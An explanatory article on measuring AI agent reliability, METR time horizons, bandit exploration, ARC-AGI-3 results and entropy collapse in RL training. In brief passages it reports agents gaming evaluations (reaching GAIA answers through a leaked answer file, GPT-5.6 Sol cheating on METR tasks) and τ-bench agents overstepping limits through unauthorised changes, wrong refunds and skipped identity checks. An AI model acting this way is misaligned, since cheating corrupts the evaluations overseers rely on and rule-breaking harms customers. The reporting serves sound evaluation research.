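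The Princeton University researchers took their idea of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where good average performance is not enough to certify a machine. They divide it into four dimensions: *consistency* (in outcomes, steps and costs), *robustness* (to failing tools, changed data formats and rephrased requests), *predictability* (whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail) and *safety* (how often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm follows).

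The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service test, because another team had found errors in the other 24.

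Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero on the models that allowed it, but results still varied, partly because rounding errors depend on how busy the servers are. In further runs, they rephrased the instructions, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the format of the data.

### Measuring consistency

If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its *outcome consistency* on that task is (2p − 1)². Its outcome consistency on a benchmark is the average over the benchmark's tasks.

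| Success rate p | 2p − 1 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.64 |

An agent that succeeds one time in ten gets the same consistency score as one that succeeds nine times in ten, and an agent that always fails gets a perfect 1. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to separate consistency from ability. An agent that fails on a fixed set of tasks is easier to manage than one that fails at random, because its operator can send those tasks to a person.

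Five attempts give only a rough estimate of p. Four successes give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04. An agent with a true success rate of one half would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five attempts can't split evenly between successes and failures and often split very unevenly.

An earlier preprint of the study gave a zero to every task with mixed results, so succeeding in four of five attempts scored no better than succeeding in three. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the preprint used a variance estimate that was too large by a factor of 5/4, which made the score for every mixed task negative, and the formula then raised negative scores to zero. The final version, which supplies all the results here, corrects this error and closes three routes by which agents could reach the GAIA answers, including a file in the agent's own directory that contained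 the correct answer.

### What improved in two years

Accuracy climbed steadily over the 24 months of releases. Overall reliability, which averages the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

*Calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual success rate, improved noticeably. *Discrimination*, which measures whether an agent is more confident on the tasks it completes than on those it fails, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is well calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all, so its confidence can't help a user decide which results to check.

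Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed data formats. Rephrasing a request caused more trouble, and much more for some models than for others. Outcome consistency was modest throughout, and the leading models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action across runs but take them in a different order.

The safety results were better. A language model checked the full record of each τ-bench run for unauthorised changes, incorrect charges or refunds, skipped identity checks, and cases where the agent let a customer get round the airline's policy. The most recent leading models broke these rules much less often than older ones, and each company's most capable models complied best. Incorrect charges or refunds were the most common violation, and severe violations were rare.

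The safety score is one minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. Rabanser and colleagues kept it out of the overall reliability score because rare disasters barely change an average. An agent that behaved safely on 99% of tasks and did catastrophic harm on the other 1% would have a safety score of 0.99.

Across the 15 models, accuracy and overall reliability rise together, with a correlation of about 0.92 in the tracker's table. The least accurate model completed 16.7% of its tasks and had a reliability score of 0.69, while the most accurate completed 80.0% and scored 0.85. The most accurate model failed about a quarter as often as the least accurate, and its shortfall from perfect reliability was about half as large. Whether the improvement in reliability counts as small depends on the scale used.

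Some of the correlation comes from the scoring itself. The predictability score is one minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that always reports 100% confidence therefore gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. The most accurate model scored 0.81 for predictability, and it would have scored 0.84 if it had reported 80% confidence every time.

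### Why smaller models can look more consistent

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more between runs. If they are right, this is a real trade-off, because the breadth that lets a model solve harder problems also makes it less consistent. They did not test this explanation by changing one model and holding the rest fixed.

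The formula explains part of the pattern, because a model that fails at almost everything can't vary much in its outcomes. For a model with accuracy a, average outcome consistency can't fall below (2a − 1)², which is 0.44 at an accuracy of 16.7% and zero at 50%. The tracker's table has the expected shape, with outcome consistency of 0.81 to 0.87 for the four most accurate models, 0.55 for a model with 50.3% accuracy, and 0.80 for the least accurate model.

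That argument doesn't cover the consistency of an agent's steps or resource use. One model with 27.6% accuracy scored 0.75 for taking its steps in the same order and 0.79 for steady use of resources. The most accurate model scored 0.63 and 0.74. But the least accurate model scored even lower, 0.58 and 0.70, so weaker models are not always more consistent.

### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

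Two models with equal but imperfect accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. One may fail on the same tasks each time, so its developers can find and fix the failures, while the other fails on different tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would remove this difference, because a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. But they argue that developers can't rely on greater capability alone, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep setting harder ones.

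Accuracy limits how large such differences can be, because it sets a minimum for outcome consistency. A model with 99% accuracy must score at least 0.96, while one with 80% accuracy can score anywhere from 0.36 to 1. So on a fixed set of tasks, the objection eventually becomes correct for consistency as accuracy rises, but the gap reopens when people give the model harder tasks. The objection is less convincing for safety, since a model that fails only once in a hundred tasks may still delete the database when it does.

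### Time horizons at two success rates

METR, a research non-profit that measures how well AI agents work on their own, reports a *time horizon* for each model, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent spends, and METR (2026) points out that agents are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%, mostly on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks.

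METR fits a curve to each model's results. If h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, the chance of success on a task of length t is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A shallow curve puts the two horizons far apart. On its original set of tasks, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long.

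In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple account of how the two horizons should be related. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where task length is the time a human would need. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. We would expect this pattern if a task were a chain of steps and a failure at any step ended it.

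Under this model, the 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first results, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to the predicted ratio, given the noise.

Newer figures come from a larger set of tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the set grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these horizons from METR's data file as of October 2026. The last two columns add the ratio and the 80% horizon that a constant failure rate would predict.

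| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon (95% interval) | Ratio | Predicted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 49 min (21–105) | 0.17 | 95 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 66 min (32–132) | 0.19 | 114 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 70 min (27–170) | 0.10 | 232 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h | 90 min (52–159) | 0.23 | 124 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | 54 min (24–109) | 0.16 | 110 min |
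| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 h | 186 min (96–402) | 0.18 | 336 min |

All six ratios are well below the 0.32 that Ord's model predicts. For four of the models, though, the predicted 80% horizon still falls inside the measured interval, so none of those four results would refute Ord's model alone. The six results are also not independent, because the models attempted the same tasks. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is best read as 16 hours or more.

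METR's file has no 80% horizon for any newer model. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on so many tasks that METR could not settle on a 50% horizon for it either. Metavert reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success.

### A failure rate that falls

Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a reanalysis of METR's data by Hamilton (2026). Hamilton fitted a slightly more general curve, the Weibull distribution, under which

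P(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The chance of failing in the next minute is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, and Ord put the typical value at about 0.6. That value implies a ratio of 0.15 between the horizons, which is close to the figures in the table.

For the human professionals who had attempted the same tasks, k was about 0.37, which implies a ratio of only about 0.05. A wide gap between the two horizons is therefore no proof that a worker is undependable. Of two workers with the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower k does worse on short tasks and better on very long ones. (The human figure combines people of different ability, and Ord had earlier noted that such a mixture can produce a falling failure rate even if each person's rate is constant.)

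Mixing tasks of different difficulty has the same effect. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts per task. If each attempt were a coin toss, all six would end the same way on only about 3% of tasks. Most of GPT-5's failures at this length therefore came from tasks it could not do, and only the tasks with mixed results fit the idea that an agent might fail at any minute.

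The curve that METR fits also exaggerates the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Agents occasionally fail at very easy tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Errors in the estimated length of tasks probably also make the 50% horizon too long and the 80% horizon too short.

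The curves differ much more at the success rates that many jobs require. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies 37 seconds. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, and estimated that telling them apart at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, whereas METR has 228.

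### A lag in the trend, and a trade-off at fixed accuracy

The 80% horizon has grown along with the 50% horizon. If models were gaining long horizons by giving up dependability, the 80% horizon would have stalled or shrunk. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons but followed a similar trend. The median ratio of 80% to 50% horizons in the table is close to one in six. Hamilton's analysis is consistent with these findings, as stronger models had a lower overall failure rate and k showed no clear connection with model size.

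If the time horizon at 50% success stays about six times as long as the horizon at 80%, and both grow exponentially, the 80% horizon trails by a fixed delay. Metavert gives METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days. At that pace, a horizon takes about eleven months to grow sixfold, so if the best models complete a task half the time, their successors would complete it four times in five about a year later.

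The data do not show that some models have traded a good 80% horizon for a better 50% one. Claude Opus 4.6 looks like an exception, because its 50% horizon is twice GPT-5.2's while their 80% horizons are almost the same, but much of the difference disappears when METR removes the failures on short tasks. METR also tested several curves by fitting them to some groups of tasks and predicting the results on others. The best predictions came from a curve with the same steepness for every model, which gives every model the same ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons.

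These are still comparisons between models, and differences in overall ability can hide a trade-off within each model. The Princeton results have the same weakness, but they do rule out the strong claim that more capable models must be less reliable, since calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size.

There is a definite trade-off when "peak capability" means the chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts. At a fixed average accuracy, pass@2 (the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds) can rise only if pass^2 (the chance that both succeed) falls. Rabanser and colleagues describe temperature as a dial between consistency and creativity for this reason. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time, for example, would score well on consistency but be of little use.

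### Buying reliability with repeated attempts

Extra computing power can also increase reliability. If three independent attempts at a question are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. When each attempt is 90% reliable, a majority of three is right 97.2% of the time, using three times the computation, and a majority of five is right 99.1% of the time.

Majority voting helps most in long chains of work. An agent that is 95% reliable at each step completes 20 steps in a row only 36% of the time. Taking the majority result of three attempts at every step would raise reliability to 99.3% per step and about 86% for the whole chain.

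These figures assume that errors are independent. If all three attempts share the same outcome half the time and are independent the other half, the majority is right 93.6% of the time, which halves the benefit of voting. If the attempts always share an outcome, the majority is right only 90% of the time, the same as a single attempt. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, so an engineer can't calculate the reliability of the group by multiplying the figures for its members.

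In METR's results, GPT-5 always succeeded or always failed on two-thirds of tasks, so repeated attempts would change nothing there. On the rest, a majority vote helps only where the model is right more often than not. If it solves half of those remaining tasks 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, a vote of three raises the first rate to 78.4% and lowers the second to 21.6%. Average accuracy on these tasks stays at 50%, but outcome consistency doubles from 0.16 to 0.32, partly because the system fails more often on the tasks it usually failed before.

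Voting also requires attempts that can be discarded. An agent cannot usefully vote on three refunds it has already issued. It has to vote on the proposed refund beforehand or make its attempts on a copy of the database. For mistakes that every copy of the agent would make, Pan and colleagues recommend independent verification, which can catch them.

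## Exploration against exploitation when an agent acts

As well as voting over repeated attempts, an agent can learn from them which approach works best, if it sees how each attempt turned out. But exploration competes with exploitation, because an attempt used on an untested approach could have been used on the best approach the agent knows.

Mathematicians study this conflict in the *bandit problem*, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A player faces several machines with unknown average payouts and plays one each round. The player sees only that machine's payout.

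*Regret* is the amount the player loses, on average, by not playing the best machine every round. If the best machine pays μ\* on average, machine i pays μᵢ, and the player chooses machine i an average of Nᵢ times, then

regret = the sum over all machines of (μ\* − μᵢ) × Nᵢ

### When one trial is worth its price

Suppose a known option gives a reward of 0.5 every round. An unknown option either always gives 0.9 (a 25% chance) or always gives 0.1 (a 75% chance). Its average reward is 0.3, so trying it lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.2 in that round. The agent then has a 25% chance of gaining an extra 0.4 in every later round, an average gain of 0.1 per round. Two later rounds exactly make up for the initial loss, so trying the unknown option raises the expected total reward only if more than three rounds remain, including the trial.

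| Rounds left | Never try | Try once, then keep the better option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 59.7 |

With ten rounds left, the trial is the right choice, even though three times out of four the player ends up with 4.6 rather than the 5.0 they would have had without it. A disappointing result is therefore not evidence that trying was a mistake. Trying early is better, because a player who waits until the eighth round of ten can only expect to break even.

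If a player never tries the unknown option, their regret grows by an average of 0.1 each round, but if they try it once, their total regret averages 0.3 however long the game lasts.

### Regret when payouts are noisy

One trial is enough in the case above because each option always pays the same. But if one machine pays out on 60% of plays and another on 50%, a single play of each is weak evidence of which is better. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that regret in such problems must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, T.

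For machines that pay either 0 or 1, let q be the best machine's success rate and p a worse machine's. In the long run, the player has to play the worse machine at least about ln(T)/D times, where

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D measures how quickly one can tell from the worse machine's results that it is worse. For rates of 60% and 50%, D is about 0.02. That gives roughly 340 plays of the worse machine in a thousand rounds and 680 in a million, so the regret is about 34 and 68 respectively.

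The logarithm comes from the risk of abandoning the best machine too soon. If the best machine looks bad after n plays, a player who abandons it loses something in every remaining round, so the loss is proportional to T. The chance of being misled this way shrinks roughly as exp(−nD). To keep the expected loss small, the player needs that chance to be about 1/T, which takes ln(T)/D plays.

Lai and Robbins assumed that each machine's payouts are independent draws from a distribution that never changes, that the player learns nothing about one machine from another's results, and that the player can always go back to a machine. They also considered only methods that do reasonably well whichever machine is best. Without that condition, someone who always plays machine three would have zero regret whenever machine three was best.

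*Upper-confidence* methods reach the logarithmic rate by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each machine's average payout so far, then playing the machine with the highest total. In a common version, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the player has played that machine. Suppose that after 100 rounds machine A has paid out on 60% of 80 plays and machine B on 45% of 20. A's total is 0.60 + 0.34 = 0.94 and B's is 0.45 + 0.68 = 1.13, so the player tries B next. If B keeps paying out at a low rate, its average stays low while its bonus shrinks, and the player tries it less often.

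*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, uses chance instead. The player keeps a probability distribution over each machine's true success rate, draws one value from each distribution, and plays the machine with the highest value. A machine with few plays has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest value and gets played. For payouts of 0 or 1, Thompson sampling matches the Lai–Robbins bound in the long run, including the constant.

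Simpler strategies do much worse. Someone who picks a machine at random 5% of the time and otherwise plays the better one has a regret of about 2,500 over a million rounds, because the random plays never become rarer. Raising a language model's temperature to make it explore has a similar weakness, because it adds variety without directing the extra trials to the options whose payoffs are most uncertain.

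A player who tries each machine once and then always plays the one with the best record can get stuck on the worse machine permanently. There is a 20% chance that the 60% machine fails on its first play and the 50% machine succeeds. The better machine's record then stays at zero, so the player never returns to it.

### Free trials, destructive trials and single attempts

A simulator can remove the conflict. If the player can test the unknown option on a perfect copy, the trial no longer loses the player 0.2, and it is worth making even with one real round left. Exploration then takes only time and computing power, though an inaccurate simulator may mislead the player.

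Trials are less worthwhile when they can destroy something. Suppose the bad version of the unknown option pays 0.1 and then breaks both machines. With ten rounds left, a trial is worth about 2.3 on average, against 5.0 for the known option, and the gap widens in a longer game. If the bad version breaks the machines only one time in ten, a trial is worthwhile when at least five rounds remain. If it breaks them more than about 27% of the time, a trial is never worthwhile. The Lai–Robbins result does not apply here because the player can't go back to a broken machine, so irreversible actions need separate rules about caution.

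On a task with one attempt, the agent has no later attempt in which to use what it learns, so the player in the example should take the known 0.5. But an attempt can contain many smaller actions, and if each counts as a round, the agent can still explore. For example, an agent that may submit only one repair to a program can read the code and run tests first.

### Language models as bandit players

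In *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play simple bandit games described in text. In a typical game, one button paid out 60% of the time and four others 40%. In many runs, the model failed in the same way as the record-following player, settling on a button early and never returning to the best one. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned step by step and the experimenters gave it a summary of each button's results instead of the raw history.

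In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Thomas Schmied and colleagues found similar greediness in Google's small Gemma 2 models. The models often correctly worked out which option to try but then chose the one with the best record. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning made them explore more, although training a model for correct answers can narrow what it tries.

Early fixation also appears outside bandit games. *Do You Get the Hint?* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2025) tested seven models on the board game Concept, in which one player chooses clues from a fixed list of 118 and another guesses the word. The models guessed from clues that people had given in online games. No model guessed more than 40% of the words, while people guessed over 90%, and the models had trouble correcting their initial hypotheses when new clues arrived.

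The gap between models and people is partly due to the set-up. In one version the models had ten guesses per word, and people found only 63% of the words within ten guesses. In the other version clues arrived step by step, but the clue-giver had chosen them in response to a person's wrong guesses, not the model's. None of the seven models was among the strongest even in 2025, so the study is better evidence that fixation occurs than that it persists in newer systems.

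### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration with small turn-based games that ARC Prize designed to be unlike existing ones. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can use some combination of five keys, an undo key and a click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and 55 fully private games for a competition.

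One move in these games, unlike one play of a slot machine, can reveal a rule that governs many later moves. The Lai–Robbins assumptions therefore don't hold, and a player who has understood a game has little reason to keep exploring. Mistakes also do little harm, since a player can undo a move or restart a level, though this takes extra actions.

Each game has several levels. If an agent completes a level in a actions and the human baseline is h, the report defines

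level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the testers who completed it. An agent that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 would score 1%, and an unfinished level scores zero. But to save money, ARC Prize stops an agent at five times the baseline, when it could score at most 4% on the level.

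Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent can't make up for an unfinished level by being very fast on the others. The total score is the average over all games.

The report gives two different maximum scores for a level, 132% (1.15²) in its formula and 115% in its text. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a visual harness for these games, gives the official scorer as min(1.15, (h/a)²), which agrees with the text. The difference affects scores only on levels where the agent beats the human baseline.

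An agent can lose points by exploring too much or too little. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions. A thorough agent that always finishes in 30 scores (20/30)², or 44%. A hasty agent commits to its first theory, finishing in 20 actions if the theory is right and never finishing if it is wrong. It matches the thorough agent's score on average if it is right 44% of the time. If the ratio were not squared, it would have to be right 67% of the time, so squaring favours early commitment.

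ARC Prize counts only moves in the game, not reasoning or tool calls. An agent can explore less by thinking longer about what it has already seen, which raises computing costs but doesn't count against its score.

### From 0.50% to 62.7%, and the other 99.9%

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Simple search programs had done better in a preview competition the year before, though on only three hidden games. The winner scored 12.58% with a small network that predicted which actions would change the screen. The two leading entries tried as many actions as they could, hoping to find a solution by chance.

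GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 0.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for Opus 5 on 24 July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep.

Astra's 62.7% on the semi-private games is probably above what an average human tester would score. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve every game means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one, not that the average tester would score 100%.

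Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, the harness that keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses its history. OpenAI had examined why GPT-5.6 Sol did worse without these features. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

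A bandit player who forgets earlier results has to gather the same information again. Similarly, GPT-4 in 2024 explored well only if someone else kept the records. Some of what looks like poor exploration is therefore poor memory. Memory mattered more than reasoning effort for Astra, which scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, but 62.7% with the Standard harness at maximum effort. ARC Prize found that the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens on the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses.

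Many reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW later pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the two figures came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, told The Decoder that general-purpose settings open to all of a provider's customers are fair if testers report the settings and the cost, but that harnesses custom-made for the benchmark are not.

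He objects to custom harnesses because the people who build them may have done the exploring. In one public game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. In another, the model scored 0.0% with and without it. ARC Prize concluded that the model could play when someone supplied the right strategy, but such strategies did not carry over to unfamiliar games.

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, so its high score did not come from using extra moves to gather information. The baseline understates how efficient people can be, because ARC Prize paid its testers a bonus for finishing games and not for saving actions. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more trial moves than people even when they succeeded, but it found that frontier models generally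 finish in about as many actions as people once they have grasped the rules.

Part of the explanation may be that Astra models the game and plans within the model. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote programs to simulate each game, search for solutions and check its predictions against what happened. For a maze with guards, it began with a navigation program and later added combat and moving patrols. Trials in these simulations used computation but no moves in the game.

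### Later scores and the public games

By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The leaderboard includes results from both harnesses, so these scores may not be comparable with the earlier 62.7%.

Other models on the same list score far lower on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which give all the evidence from the start, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0%, 61.3% and 2.82% on the same three tests. A model can evidently be good at inferring rules from given examples and still fail when it has to gather the evidence itself, remember it and act on it.

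Scores on the 25 public games are weaker evidence of exploration. Liew (2026), an independent researcher, claims in *Explore Before You Solve* that all of them can be beaten with strategies that require no intelligence. By his count, ten can be beaten with a single blind action, five with a probing move followed by one more action, and most of the rest by repeating the same action. He also reports a software fault that lets a player bypass 18 of the games in one step.

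The claim is hard to reconcile with ARC Prize's checks, in which levels after the introductory one had to remain unbeaten after a million steps of random play. Liew may be counting wins on introductory levels, which ARC Prize made easy on purpose, or wins that exploit the software. In any case, ARC Prize doesn't accept public scores as a measure of progress, and Liew regards the private games as the real test.

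## How training for correct answers narrows what a model tries

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a model learns only from the solutions it produces during training. If training makes it write nearly the same solution every time, it stops finding new ones, just as a player who settles on one slot machine too early stops learning about the others.

### Why rewarding success reduces variety

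In a common training method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to each problem, often 8 or 16. A checker gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Every token in the answer then gets the same *advantage*:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one.

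In an invented example, a model knows two correct methods for a problem. It uses method X in 30% of its answers and method Y in 3%, and the other 67% are wrong. X appears in 94% of groups of eight answers and Y in 22%, so training reinforces X much more often. If each update follows the average gradient of the reward and all wrong answers count as one option, the model will use X 98.2% of the time and Y 0.8% when its success rate reaches 99%. Y will then appear in only 6% of groups. Y's share falls even though it always earns the full reward, because the probabilities must sum to one and X's grows faster.

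Training a model to favor one method over another does no harm on a problem that the favored method solves. But the same weights produce the model's answers to every other problem, including any on which the favored method fails and the other works.

Entropy puts a number on the narrowing. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

An even split between two tokens gives an entropy H of 0.69, a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06, and certainty gives 0. The effective number of options is exp(H), which is 2, 1.06 and 1 in these cases. Researchers usually average H over all the tokens a model writes.

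In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived how each update changes a model's entropy. Roughly, entropy falls when likely tokens tend to have high advantages, and rises when rare tokens do. A model that is already fairly good tends to be right when it is confident, so its entropy usually falls. In their run with Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance between probability and advantage stayed positive throughout training. A few tokens contributed disproportionately to the fall in entropy. The top 0.02% had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

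Low entropy then slows further learning. If all eight answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the group. Half of all groups of eight contain no correct answer when the success rate is 8.3%, and more than 99% contain none when it is 0.1%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes this cycle in a model that had already made 5.8 passes over example solutions before reinforcement learning began. Between steps 50 and 200, the model's token entropy fell from 0.013 to 0.005 and its pass@10 collapsed.

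### The entropy–performance law

Cui and colleagues found that a simple formula linked entropy to accuracy on validation problems during training:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

R is the accuracy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and set of training data. In this formula, accuracy rises linearly as exp(H), the effective number of options, falls towards one. When H reaches zero, exp(H) is 1 and accuracy reaches its maximum, b − a.

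With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.65, accuracy is 25% at an entropy of 0.69, 43% at 0.1 and 45% at zero. Once a model's entropy has fallen to 0.1, its accuracy can rise by only two more percentage points, however long training continues.

The researchers fitted the law to 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families. They used mathematics and programming tasks and evaluated the models on eight public benchmarks. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the improvement occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one point. Changing the training algorithm did not change the curve for Qwen2.5-7B.

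The law covers only runs in which nobody acts to preserve entropy, and Cui and colleagues accept that it may not be universal, since other models and training data have shown different patterns. A good fit also does not prove that losing entropy causes the gain in accuracy. In an ordinary run, accuracy rises and levels off while entropy falls and levels off, and a curve with two adjustable constants can fit many such pairs. A better test is to hold entropy steady and see whether accuracy still rises.

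### One attempt against many

If training only concentrates a model on some of the solutions it could already produce, the trained model should do better than the original with one attempt and worse with many. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

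The mathematics experiments compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The largest k was 1,024 for AIME and AMC and 128 for most of the rest. Similar comparisons covered programming tests, including LiveCodeBench, and two sets of visual mathematics problems.

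The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

Lucky guesses could explain part of this, because an AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. They found valid reasoning for at least five of the seven problems the base model solved and four of the six the trained model solved. The base models also overtook the trained ones in the same way on programming tests, where guessing is nearly useless.

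The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 similar ones and on MATH500. The table gives percentages.

| Training steps | Similar problems, pass@1 | Similar problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
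| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

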